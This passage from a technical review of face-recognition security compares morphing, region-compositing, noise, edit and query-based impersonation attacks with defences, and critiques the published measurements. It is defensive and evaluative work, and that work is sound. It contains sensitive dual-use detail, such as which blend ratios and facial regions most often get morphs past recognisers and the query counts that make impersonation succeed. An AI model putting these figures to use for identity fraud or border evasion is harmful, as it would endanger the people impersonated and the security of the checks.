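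Ferrara and Franco measured this rate for three commercial recognisers at an FMR of 0.1%. One set of morphs came from a collection described in *Morphing Attack Detection* (Raja, Ferrara and colleagues, 2020), with live photographs taken as if at a border gate. Equal blends matched both people 79.5% of the time on average, and blends with 30% of the second person did so 31.9% of the time. After the morphs were printed and scanned, as in a real passport application, the rates were 72.9% and 31.6%. An uneven blend is more likely to get past the passport officer because it looks more like the applicant, but less likely to get the other person through the gate.

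### Colour matters more than shape

The usual method of morphing has two steps, and the attacker can control them separately. Software marks corresponding landmarks in both photographs and moves each pair to a position in between. If a corner of the mouth is at horizontal position 40 in A's photograph and 50 in B's, a warping factor of 0.3 puts it at 43. The software then blends the colours:

$$I(p) = (1 - \alpha_B)\, I_A(w_A(p)) + \alpha_B\, I_B(w_B(p))$$

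Here *w<sub>A</sub>* and *w<sub>B</sub>* give the point in each photograph that warping moves to pixel *p*, and *α<sub>B</sub>* is B's share of the colour. Pasting one photograph over the other at half opacity uses the same sum without first matching the shapes, so the result can have two sets of eyes.

Ferrara and Franco made 560 morphs for each combination of the two factors. These are the average MMPMRs for the three recognisers:

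| B's share of the colour | Shape entirely A's | Shape 20% B's | Shape halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 30% | 29.7% | 38.8% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 78.5% | 87.7% | 94.2% |

Moving A's features halfway to B's positions had almost no effect without B's colours, whereas B's colours at half strength were enough for 78.5% of morphs even when the shape stayed A's. Dabouei and colleagues' warps defeated a recogniser nearly every time, but they had full access to the network, chose each movement to mislead it, and only needed it to stop identifying the face as A.

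The 1.1% in the first cell is a control, because those pictures contain nothing of B. It is about ten times the FMR, perhaps because some of the pairs already looked alike.

### Combining separate regions

A morph blends two entire faces. In *Deep Composite Face Image Attacks*, Singh and Ramachandra (2022) instead combined selected regions, which is closer to putting B's eyes and nose on A's face. A segmentation network divides each photograph into skin, eyes, nose, mouth, hair and background. The software takes some regions from each person and overlays them at half opacity. An image generator then redraws the picture as one coherent face, filling in any parts that came from neither person.

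The method can make 526 distinct composites of two people, depending on which regions are chosen. The researchers made all of them for each of 1,000 pairs, using computer-generated faces so that they could publish the results. They enrolled each composite in four recognisers and counted a success if pictures of both people matched it at an FMR of 0.1%.

| From the first person | From the second person | ArcFace | MagFace | VGGFace | FaceNet |
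|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Eyes | 67.3% | 67.3% | 65.4% | 96.1% |
| Skin | Nose | 58.1% | 58.2% | 64.4% | 97.7% |
| Skin, eyes, nose | Mouth | 70.4% | 70.4% | 66.4% | 95.5% |
| Skin, eyes, nose | Skin, eyes, mouth | 84.2% | 84.2% | 70.5% | 97.2% |
| All six regions | All six regions | 89.9% | 89.8% | 71.9% | 97.0% |

Composites with more regions from both people generally did better. With only two regions, the generator has to fill in most of the face, so the result loses some of both identities. The average over all 526 combinations was 52.4%, based on the most resistant recogniser in each case.

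These rates probably overstate what compositing alone can do, because Singh and Ramachandra paired faces that were already similar, matching each with its nearest or second-nearest neighbour according to ArcFace. FaceNet's rate of 96% for one person's skin and another's eyes suggests that it may have matched some pairs even before compositing, and testing that would require comparing the two unaltered faces. The column for ArcFace or MagFace may also be a mistake, since the two differ by at most 0.2 percentage points on all 14 combinations that the paper lists, but by 8 to 18 points on the same combinations made with an older method.

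The paper's study of human viewers used a flawed standard of correctness. In the study, 51 people judged whether each face was real or a composite. They got only 46% of the unmodified faces right, which is worse than guessing. But a computer had generated those faces too, so a viewer who called one manipulated was right that it wasn't real, and the study counted that answer as an error.

### When ignoring the change is the mistake

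Noise attacks exploit a network that reacts to changes it should ignore. A network can also ignore changes that it should react to. Tramèr and colleagues call a picture an invariance-based adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

$$g(x') = g(x), \qquad O(x') \neq O(x) \text{ and } O(x') \neq \bot, \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

In this kind of example, the right answer changes but the system's answer stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019. They set no limit on the size of the change and looked for pictures that left a network's internal features the same. The swap of Denzel Washington's face that Amazon's service still identified as Jamie Foxx may be an example in this looser sense, without a size limit, if viewers saw Washington in the picture.

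Tramèr and colleagues tested the bounded version on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. For each digit, their method looks for the closest example of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and applies as little of the difference as it can. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as a success if at least 70% agreed on a new digit. The method succeeded for 55 of 100 pictures with few changed pixels, and for 37 of 100 with an L∞ limit of 0.4. When one of the researchers edited pictures by hand within the same limit, 88% of the edits succeeded.

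Models trained to resist attacks did worse on these pictures than an ordinary network. When changing a few pixels made people see a new digit, the ordinary network agreed with them 80% of the time and the five hardened models 27% to 58% of the time, though two of the five were built to resist a different kind of attack. One certified model had a valid proof of at least 87% accuracy against any L∞ change of up to 0.4, but the proof treats the original label as correct even when people see a new digit. On the 100 automatically made pictures at that limit, the model kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

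The cause is a mismatch between the norm and human judgement. Let *ε\** be the size of the smallest change that gives a picture a different true label. A model trained to ignore only changes smaller than *ε\** can still react to larger ones that mean nothing, but if it is trained to ignore larger changes too, it will miss some that matter. A better measure of distance would solve the problem only if it placed every picture closer to all those with the same label than to any with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the original task; for faces, the measure would already be a perfect recogniser.

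The earlier half-transparent paste and one-pixel shift, with L2 sizes of 12.4 and 13.1, show the same mismatch. If a recogniser had to ignore every L2 change up to 13.1 to cover the shift, it would also have to ignore B's face pasted at up to about 53% opacity. Ignoring B's face would be correct by provenance, but wrong by the viewer standard once the face is opaque enough for people to see B.

Face recognition may not have this problem at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues found that digit models trained to resist L∞ changes smaller than 0.1 were already more vulnerable to their invariance attacks than an ordinary network. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training pictures reduced this vulnerability but did not remove it. However, digits are mostly black and white, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on faces. An engineer who trains a recogniser on composites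 must also decide how to label them. Labelling them all "A" teaches the network to disregard B's features, even in pictures where any viewer would say the person is B.

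## How should robustness be measured for each kind?

To measure robustness, a tester chooses a set of altered versions of each source image, decides what the right answer is, and counts the source images for which the system is right on every altered version. For norm-bounded noise, the set contains every image within the bound, and the right answer is the person in the source image. For meaningful edits, the tester has to choose the range of edit settings and, for composites, which person counts as correct.

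### Accuracy at every budget

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of source images for which no picture within the budget makes the system wrong. If *g* is the system's answer and *y<sub>i</sub>* the right answer for source image *x<sub>i</sub>*, then over *N* images

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i)\big]$$

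Accuracy under a norm-bounded attack cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. Accuracy at 8/255 is only one point on the curve of accuracy against ε. The curves of two systems can cross, so the system that is more accurate at 8/255 may be less accurate at another budget. A tester can draw the curve by running PGD at a series of budgets, or by using an attack that looks for the smallest successful change to each image.

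Nobody can try every picture in the set, so an attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The limit is informative only if the attack is strong and adaptive, meaning the tester designed it with knowledge of the defence. For example, if a system shifts each crop at random before processing it, noise computed for one crop may fail where noise averaged over many crops, like Rony's in the 2022 contest, may succeed. *FACESEC*, a 2021 framework for testing face recognition, notes that adaptive attacks have broken many of the defences proposed for it.

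Running the attack at an L∞ budget of 0.5 is also a simple way to test it. At that budget, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no system can do better than chance. If the measured accuracy is above chance, the attack is failing to find adversarial pictures that must exist.

A certified radius, the distance from the source image that a proof covers, gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper limit. Suppose an attack at 8/255 fools a system on 30 of 100 images, and the proof covers 45 others at that distance. Robust accuracy is then between 45% and 70%, because the status of the remaining 25 images is unknown.

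### Average and worst case

Suppose a tester pastes B's face into A's photograph at nine positions, with five values each of scale, rotation and opacity, and that viewers would still identify the person as A in every edited image. That makes 1,125 edits per pair (9 × 5 × 5 × 5), or 101,250 for the 90 pairs of the 2022 contest. A system that identifies 98% of them correctly makes 2,025 errors.

If the errors are spread evenly, every pair has 22 or 23 edits that fool the system. An attacker who can try them all succeeds on every pair, so the worst-case accuracy is zero. If the errors are concentrated on two pairs, the average accuracy is the same, but the worst-case accuracy is 88 out of 90, or 97.8%. Even a system that is right on 99.9% of the edits could fail on every pair, since one error per pair is enough.

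The average is the better measure when nobody is choosing the settings, for example when a second face appears in the background by accident. The worst case describes an attacker with unlimited queries. Most attackers are between these two cases. If the errors are spread evenly, someone who tries ten different edits at random has about an 18% chance of fooling the system on a given pair, rising to 64% with 50 tries and 88% with 100. Evaluations should therefore report success as a function of the number of queries, as they report accuracy under noise as a function of ε.

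### Searching through rotations and shifts

Finding the worst case takes a good search, and the best one for noise can be a poor choice for edits. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction. They compared three searches:

- The grid search tried 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, 775 combinations in all.
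- The gradient search took 200 steps of PGD on the three settings instead of on the pixels.
- The "worst of ten" search tried ten random combinations and kept the worst.

The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR10), and ImageNet.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
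| One random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On both sets of photographs, the gradient search did about as well as a single random try. A tester who relied on it would have put the CIFAR10 network's robust accuracy at 63% instead of 3%. The network's error rises and falls many times as the angle and shift change, so following the gradient usually leads to a minor peak. For noise, different runs of PGD tend to end at similarly high errors.

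The errors were concentrated in some of the pictures. If every CIFAR10 picture had the same 61% chance of being classified correctly on each random try, only 0.7% would be classified correctly on all ten tries, but 20.1% were.

The same change in training can also affect average and worst-case accuracy differently. When Engstrom and colleagues trained the ImageNet network on randomly rotated and shifted pictures, its average accuracy on random transformations rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but its worst-case accuracy under the grid search rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%.

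A grid can miss failures between its points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tested 7,500 transformations and found only slightly lower accuracy than with a coarser grid. This suggests that a coarser grid misses few failures when an edit has three settings, but it doesn't show the same for a pasted face, which has seven. The paper's accuracies don't carry over to face recognition, because face images are usually aligned first.

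### A budget for semantic edits

Rotation and position have natural units, but a smile doesn't. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, gave such edits something close to a norm. They moved the latent code of a StyleGAN face along five directions: pose, age, gender, smile and glasses. If *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the movement in direction *i* and *ε<sub>i</sub>* the most they allowed in that direction alone, the permitted edits satisfy

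$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\varepsilon_i}\right)^2 \le 1$$

The limits were 0.5 each for pose, age and glasses, 0.2 for gender, and 0.8 for smile. Moving the pose by 0.3 and the smile by 0.64 uses (0.3/0.5)² + (0.64/0.8)² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which leaves no room to change age, glasses or gender.

The researchers generated 100,000 artificial people and attacked 5,000 of them using PGD with ten restarts. An attack succeeded if the network matched the edited face to someone else in the collection. They also scaled the whole budget down and up. The table gives the robust accuracy of ArcFace and of two FaceNet models trained on different collections of photographs.

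| Budget | ArcFace | FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | FaceNet (VGGFace2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the standard | 98.3% | 95.4% | 93.3% |
| Standard | 84.9% | 76.9% | 71.0% |
| Eight times the standard | 4.1% | 12.6% | 7.3% |

ArcFace is the most robust of the three at the first two budgets and the least robust at the largest. The reversal may not mean much, because edits of that size can turn the face into a different person's.

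Robust accuracy also fell as the gallery grew, from around 85% with 5,000 people to around 70% with a million, because a slightly altered face had more lookalikes to match. An evasion rate measured on a small gallery will therefore underestimate the rate on a large one.

A second attack, FAB, searched for the smallest successful edit. It fooled ArcFace on all 5,000 faces, but only three of its edits were within the standard budget. FAB alone would put ArcFace's robust accuracy at 99.9%, although PGD had found about 755 failures within the same budget. FAB may have missed so many because it targeted only ten wrong identities per face. PGD may have missed some too, since it followed gradients over only five settings.

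Pérez and colleagues also computed certificates, which guaranteed very little within the standard budget. A missing guarantee doesn't show whether an attack would succeed, and the certificates apply to a modified classifier that averages its answers over many random edits. The certificates therefore don't support their conclusion that stronger attacks could fool the models.

### Who decides that the person hasn't changed?

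The researchers chose the standard budget by inspecting generated faces, which they thought "arguably" still showed the same people. If viewers would see a different person in some of the successful edits, the 84.9% figure understates ArcFace's robustness.

Most existing human tests measure something else, such as whether a picture looks modified. *How Real Is Real?* (2024), an early version of the SCOOTER framework, proposes a 13-minute online study of this kind. Participants first take a colour-blindness test, because many attacks change colours, and then pick out the modified picture in several practice pairs. Some of the later pictures are attention checks.

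A study of faces could use similar checks but should ask participants whether two pictures show the same person. It would need unaltered pairs for comparison, since people also make mistakes on those, and it should record whether participants know the faces. Software could reduce the work. Fazlija and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, consistently flagged pictures from four of their six attacks. But noticing a modification is easier than deciding whether the picture still shows the same person.

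### Changing one piece of the attacker's knowledge at a time

*FACESEC* separates the network's architecture from its training data and tests what an attacker gains by knowing each. Its attacks are PGD noise at 8/255 and printed patterns on glasses, stickers and face masks, where a pixel can take any value. When the attacker doesn't know the architecture, the attack uses four other networks as substitutes. These are the evasion rates for FaceNet:

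| Attack | Closed-set: knows neither | Knows the training data | Knows the architecture | Knows both | Open-set: knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD noise | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| Glasses | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% | 54% |
| Stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% | 13% |
| Face mask | 30% | 42% | 83% | 100% | 62% |

When the attacker has full knowledge, every attack works, so the test can't separate them. When the attacker has none, noise does far better than the other attacks in the closed-set system, where the network picks one of 100 names. In the open-set system, which compares embeddings at a false match rate of 0.1%, the mask does slightly better than noise. The change is larger for another network, VGGFace, where noise is the best of the four attacks in the closed-set test, at 40%, and the worst in the open-set test, at 26%.

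*FACESEC* concludes that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training data. The closed-set results may exaggerate this difference. Each closed-set network started from the published parameters of an open-set one. If the attacker's substitute with the same architecture also started from those parameters, the attacker had a near-copy of the system. Each test also used only 100 photographs, so small differences could be due to chance.

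The ranking changes again when one pattern must work on many faces. When the same pattern had to fool a closed-set network on 20 people at once, noise succeeded 3% to 21% of the time, depending on the network, and masks succeeded 56% to 91% of the time.

### What a threshold can hide

*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) reports the FNMR for clean and disturbed pictures at FMRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. This format is good because it shows how often the system fails without an attack. But the thresholds come from only 50 people, who form 1,225 pairs. At an FMR of 0.1%, about one pair lies above the threshold, so a single pair of lookalikes could shift the threshold. The paper also counts an attack on a person as successful if their FNMR rises at all, so a tiny increase counts the same as a complete failure.

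Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, tested impersonation on Amazon Rekognition's face comparison tool at three thresholds. The default is 80, and Amazon recommends at least 99 for law enforcement. With 100 queries per identity on LFW, the success rates were:

| Version of the attack | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack, repeated on the current service | 21.1% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
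| Better estimate of the target's embedding | 99.7% | 98.2% | 56.1% |
| Better estimate and better face generator | 99.9% | 99.8% | 92.8% |

The last two versions look the same at the default threshold but differ by almost 37 percentage points at a threshold of 99. The number of queries also matters. Attack success approaches 100% by 60 queries at the two lower thresholds, but at 99 it stays low until about 50 queries and then rises sharply. A test that stopped at 40 queries would have made the 99 threshold look much safer than it is.

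This reconstruction attack estimates the target's embedding from the scores and generates a new face to match it. It has no source image, so it is neither a norm-bounded perturbation nor an edit. Kim and colleagues say that the generated faces look unlike the target, although some score higher than a second genuine photograph of that person. If viewers agree that the faces look unlike the target, these high scores are clear errors by the system.

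The 92.8% figure therefore doesn't show how well noise or a pasted face would do at 99. It also depends on the attacker being able to read 100 scores against the enrolled face, which an ordinary login wouldn't allow. The count of 100 queries leaves out a one-off preparation stage on the same service, and the researchers submitted files directly to the tool rather than attacking a deployed system.

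A score of 99 isn't an FMR either. Against three open-source systems that the attacker had no inside knowledge of, the attack succeeded 33% to 89% of the time at an estimated FMR of one in a million. The thresholds for that FMR came from samples of 4,096 people, or about 8.4 million pairs each, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, which is a much firmer basis than 1,225 pairs.

### Comparing success with the false match rate

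A success rate far below 1% can also be significant. A master face is an artificial face made to match as many different people as possible. The attacker knows nothing about the target and sees only "accept" or "reject". Trying *Q* ordinary faces succeeds with a probability of roughly *Q* times the false match rate, so a master face attack has to beat that baseline. Later studies found that the original master faces did not beat it on modern networks.

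Paik and colleagues made new ones tailored to a particular commercial service by studying how it scores pictures of other people. On Amazon's tool, with LFW photographs as targets, they report these impersonation rates:

| Tries | FMR | Ordinary faces | Master faces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.493% | 1.365% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.049% | 0.143% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.046% | 6.6 |
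| 30 | 0.1% | 2.920% | 5.218% | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.01% | 0.294% | 0.817% | 2.8 |
| 30 | 0.001% | 0.041% | 0.114% | 2.8 |

The master faces succeed more often than the baseline in every comparison, but they still nearly always fail. The paper's headline 9.5-fold improvement comes from an open-source network at an FMR of 0.001%, where the success rate rose from 0.008% to 0.076%. LFW has 13,233 photographs, so 0.076% is at most ten of them, which makes the ratio uncertain.

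Small match rates matter more when the system searches a gallery. If the chance of matching one enrolled person is *ρ*, and matches are independent, the chance of matching at least one of *N* people is 1 − (1 − *ρ*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With 1,000 people, the chance rises from 0.049% to 39% for five ordinary faces at an FMR of 0.01%, and from 0.143% to 76% for master faces.

The 0.143% can't be compared directly with the reconstruction attack's 92.8%, because the reconstruction attacker had 100 scores for the target's face, while the other had five tries with yes-or-no answers.

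### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Equal noise budgets don't guarantee a fair comparison between attacks. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) re-examined attacks that protect photographs from recognition, including TIP-IM. In one run, the protocol it criticizes put TIP-IM last of four attacks by 42.4 percentage points. When the faces were properly aligned, TIP-IM scored within the range of the other three. This reversal remained when the attacks had equal noise budgets.

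A comparison between noise and edits should hold six things equal:

- Access: both attackers see the same outputs, and both have the same substitute models and photographs of the target.
- Queries: the count includes preparation and failed attempts, and the tester reports success at several limits, such as 1, 10 and 100.
- Threshold: each system has one threshold for both attacks, set at a stated FMR on enough pairs to measure it. The tester also reports how often unaltered pictures succeed.
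- Identities: both attacks use the same pairs of people and the same gallery, and neither gets to choose targets who already look like the source.
- Preprocessing: the system runs its own detector, alignment and resizing on every altered picture, and the tester saves the crop to see which face the network received.
- Similarity: the limit has to be one that neither kind of attack can exploit. SSIM favours a face pasted in the corner, while a small L∞ budget rules out almost any visible paste. A better rule would use viewers who know A and B. A picture would count only if a fixed share of them, say 70%, name A and see nobody else in it.

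## Does a defence against one kind stop the other?

A defence against one kind of attack mostly doesn't stop the other. Engineers can retrain the network, clean up each picture before the network processes it, look for signs of tampering, or restrict what a user can send. Retraining and cleaning can reduce the effect of noise, but in tests they have done much less against large, visible changes. Tamper detectors often miss kinds of changes that were absent from their training data. The measures that help against both kinds of attack mostly work outside the network, by limiting the attacker's attempts or controlling the camera.

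### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer on the worst picture within a budget. With *w* for the network's parameters and *L* for a loss that is high when the answer is wrong, engineers solve

$$\min_w \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i)} L(w;\, x', y_i)$$

The inner maximum is the problem an attacker tries to solve, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For each batch of pictures, engineers run a few steps of PGD to find damaging noise, then adjust the parameters so that the network gives the noisy pictures their original labels. With seven steps of PGD, each adjustment takes about eight passes through the network instead of one.

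The formula rewards correct answers only inside *B<sub>ε</sub>*. Qiu and colleagues tested what happens outside it with SemanticAdv, their attack that blends feature maps inside an image generator. They trained a network to recognise ten people, with and without PGD noise of up to eight levels, and measured its accuracy:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | PGD noise | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
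| Ordinary | 93.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 86.7% | 46.7% | 10% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 30 pictures. If so, the hardened network got 14 right under PGD and 3 under SemanticAdv. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Only PGD had a limit on how much it could change a picture, so the test can't show whether the gap comes from the kind of change or the amount.

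Engineers could replace *B<sub>ε</sub>* with a set of edits, but training on one set may not help against another. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* tested object classifiers and found that training against one type of change can even make a network more vulnerable to another.

### What a guarantee covers

Adversarial training comes with no proof. Randomised smoothing does, at least for a system that picks from a list of names. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network *h* on each copy, and returns the most common answer:

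$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(h(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the top name wins with probability at least *p<sub>A</sub>* and no other name exceeds *p<sub>B</sub>*, the answer can't change within an L2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The proof works because a small change to the pixel values changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes stay the same. The system estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and each answer may take thousands of network runs.

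If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, half the range of pixel values, and the top name gets 99% of the votes, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The half-transparent face in the earlier example had an L2 size of 12.4, so an opaque one would have a size of 24.8. The guarantee therefore covers the pasted face only up to an opacity of about 5%. Above that, the system may still be right, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Covering the opaque face with the same share of votes would require noise with a standard deviation above 10, which would make the original face unrecognisable.

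Other methods give guarantees over the settings of an edit instead of over pixel values. DeepG, from 2019, divides the range of settings into small boxes. For each box, it computes lower and upper limits on every pixel value, then passes these limits through the network to check that the network gives the right answer for every setting in the box. This covers the settings that fall between the points of a test grid. However, the limits get looser with every layer, so the method suits small networks.

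TSS (transformation-specific smoothing), from 2021, randomises the edit's setting. To certify brightness, for example, it brightens or darkens many copies of the picture at random and takes a vote. Two brightness changes in a row are equivalent to one, so the reasoning behind smoothing still applies, with the radius measured in brightness. Rotation is harder because rotating a picture twice blurs it differently from rotating it once. TSS therefore also checks a dense set of angles and calculates how much the picture could change between them.

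Brightness and rotation edits need only the source image, while pasting also needs a photograph of B. If the tester knows that photograph and its position, the effect of opacity is easy to bound. For example, when a value of 0.6 is pasted over a pixel of 0.2, the result lies between 0.2 and 0.32 for any opacity up to 30%. But an attacker can use a different photograph of B, and that would need a new proof. TSS would be even harder to adapt, because it would have to add random amounts of the pasted face, and its operator would not know whose face to use.

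### Filters and facial features

Filtering an image takes less computation than certifying the model's answer, and Qiu and colleagues tested three filters. Feature squeezing reduced each colour from 256 levels to 16, a slight blur averaged neighbouring pixels, and JPEG compression discarded fine detail. At a false match rate of 0.1%, SemanticAdv and CW noise both kept high success rates against all three. At 0.01%, SemanticAdv succeeded slightly more often than CW. The filters therefore failed against both the edits and the noise they were designed to counter.

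Another defence tested against both attacks was AMI, a detector that identifies neurons tied to recognisable features such as the eyes and nose. It strengthens those neurons, weakens the others, and flags a picture if the network's answer changes. AMI was no use against either attack, though its focus on recognisable features might seem better suited to detecting semantic edits. It flagged only 8% of SemanticAdv pictures and 12% of CW pictures, at a setting where it also flagged 10% of unaltered ones.

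### Black lines, flipped bits and covered eyes

An attacker who only wants to avoid recognition may not need to compute anything. In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) drew black lines across pictures, flipped high-order bits in randomly chosen pixels, or blacked out parts of the face. Flipping the highest bit changes a pixel value by 128 levels. The table shows the share of same-person pairs from PaSC, a collection of everyday snapshots, that four networks and a commercial matcher accepted at a false match rate of 1%.

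| System | Original | Lines | Flipped bits | Forehead and brow covered | Eyes covered | Beard area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial matcher | 40.3% | 24.3% | 19.1% | 13.0% | 0% | 6.2% |
| OpenFace | 39.4% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 14.9% | 6.5% | 22.6% |
| VGG-Face | 54.3% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 15.2% | 8.8% | 24.0% |
| LightCNN | 60.1% | 24.6% | 29.5% | 31.9% | 24.4% | 38.1% |
| L-CSSE | 61.2% | 43.1% | 36.9% | 29.4% | 39.1% | 39.8% |

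Black lines cut VGG-Face's acceptance rate from 54.3% to 3.2%, a larger drop than expected. The researchers distorted a random half of the pictures, so about a quarter of the pairs should contain no distortion. Those pairs alone should have kept the rate near 13.6%, a quarter of 54.3%. The larger drop probably occurred because the researchers reset the threshold for each distorted set to keep the FMR at 1%. If black lines give pictures of different people similar embeddings, the threshold has to rise, and the system then rejects clean pairs too. In a deployed system with a fixed threshold, some of these failures would instead be false matches.

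Goswami and colleagues compared the distortions, on VGG-Face only, with two computed attacks: a universal perturbation, which is a single noise pattern designed to mislead a network on most pictures, and DeepFool, which computes separate noise for each picture. They report that the distortions, made with simple image processing, reduced accuracy on PaSC about as much as the computed attacks did. The comparison is uneven because the noise was nearly invisible, whereas a black band across the eyes removes information that people also use. The computed attacks had little effect on MEDS, a second collection with better pictures.

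Their defence measured how much each layer's response to a picture differed from its average response to clean faces. When built on VGG-Face, it separated distorted from clean pictures with at least 99.7% accuracy on PaSC and 84% to 87% on MEDS, where guessing would give 50%. But its training data contained the same five distortions, so these figures don't measure its accuracy on unseen distortions. The researchers then switched off the most affected parts of the network and smoothed the picture. This raised VGG-Face's average acceptance rate on distorted PaSC pictures from 14.6% to 24.8%, still less than half the original 54.3%.

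### The 2025 challenge

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics that included two of these distortions. In one track, contestants built detectors to separate clean pictures from attacked ones, and in the other, recognisers that keep working under attack. They received examples of ten attacks. The hidden test used four: black grid lines, flipped high-order bits, and two gradient attacks computed on a substitute ArcFace model. One gradient attack, SI-FGSM, averages gradients over scaled copies of the picture, and the other, PI-FGSM, puts its noise in local patches. Contestants had received examples of PI-FGSM but not of the other three test attacks.

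The organisers published four recogniser entries from three teams. Team-Roma, which included Bunzel and Graner, blurred each picture and passed it to FaceNet. Gradient Ascent used an image-restoration network to remove noise, and SaeidUCC used adversarial training with PGD. The table gives attack success rates and includes only the better of Gradient Ascent's two entries. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the FMR and FNMR are the same.

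| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, SI-FGSM | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Evasion, PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Evasion, grid lines | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Evasion, flipped bits | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| Equal error rate with no attack | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
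| Overall score (maximum 1) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

The overall score multiplies the share of attacks that fail by 1 minus the equal error rate under attack.

The organisers' announcement, published in Financial IT as *IJCB 2025 Competition Concludes With Breakthrough Insights on Face Recognition Security* (2025), claims that many state-of-the-art recognisers perform reliably against gradient attacks but "consistently falter" on grid lines and bit manipulation. The recogniser track's results do show this contrast, and blurring explains part of it. Averaging nine neighbouring pixels reduces random noise of eight levels to about three, but a single pixel with its highest bit flipped still shifts the average by 14.

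But "reliably" overstates the result, because a gradient attack evaded the winning system 40.6% of the time. "State-of-the-art" is harder to defend, because the entries had equal error rates of 4% to 39% even without an attack. SaeidUCC's network was so weak on clean faces that its result is poor evidence about adversarial training. Gradient Ascent's 10.9% for SI-FGSM impersonation is also below its clean error rate of 12.9%, so if the organisers set the threshold at the equal error rate, the attack worked no better than using a stranger's unaltered photo.

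The claim doesn't hold for the detection track. Tremoço and colleagues report that the best detectors caught flipped bits almost perfectly and had serious trouble only with grid lines. BioLab's winning detector missed 0.19% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean pictures. Team-Roma's detector wrongly flagged only 0.43% of clean pictures but missed 8.7% of attacks, mostly grid lines.

None of the attacks in the test adapted to the defences. An attacker who knew about Team-Roma's blur could include it when computing the noise, much as Rony averaged over crops in 2022. The test also contained no pasted faces, swaps or morphs. Lines and flipped bits can stop a system from recognising someone, but they contain no part of another person's face, so the contest didn't test them for impersonation.

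### Detecting morphs, swaps and injected video

Blur and adversarial training aim to recover A's identity, while a detector of edits only has to notice the edit and reject the picture. The best evidence on unseen methods comes from morphs. Huber, Boutros and colleagues (2022), in *SYN-MAD 2022*, report a contest in which every detector trained on computer-generated faces and morphs from one program, OpenCV. The test covered five morphing methods, including two based on image generators (MIPGAN-I and MIPGAN-II). These are the equal error rates, at which a detector misses the same share of morphs as it wrongly flags of genuine photographs:

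| Detector | OpenCV | FaceMorpher | Webmorph | MIPGAN-I | MIPGAN-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphHRNet (winner) | 5.7% | 5.9% | 9.8% | 15.3% | 10.4% |
| Xception (joint third) | 7.3% | 0.6% | 14.6% | 36.9% | 44.5% |

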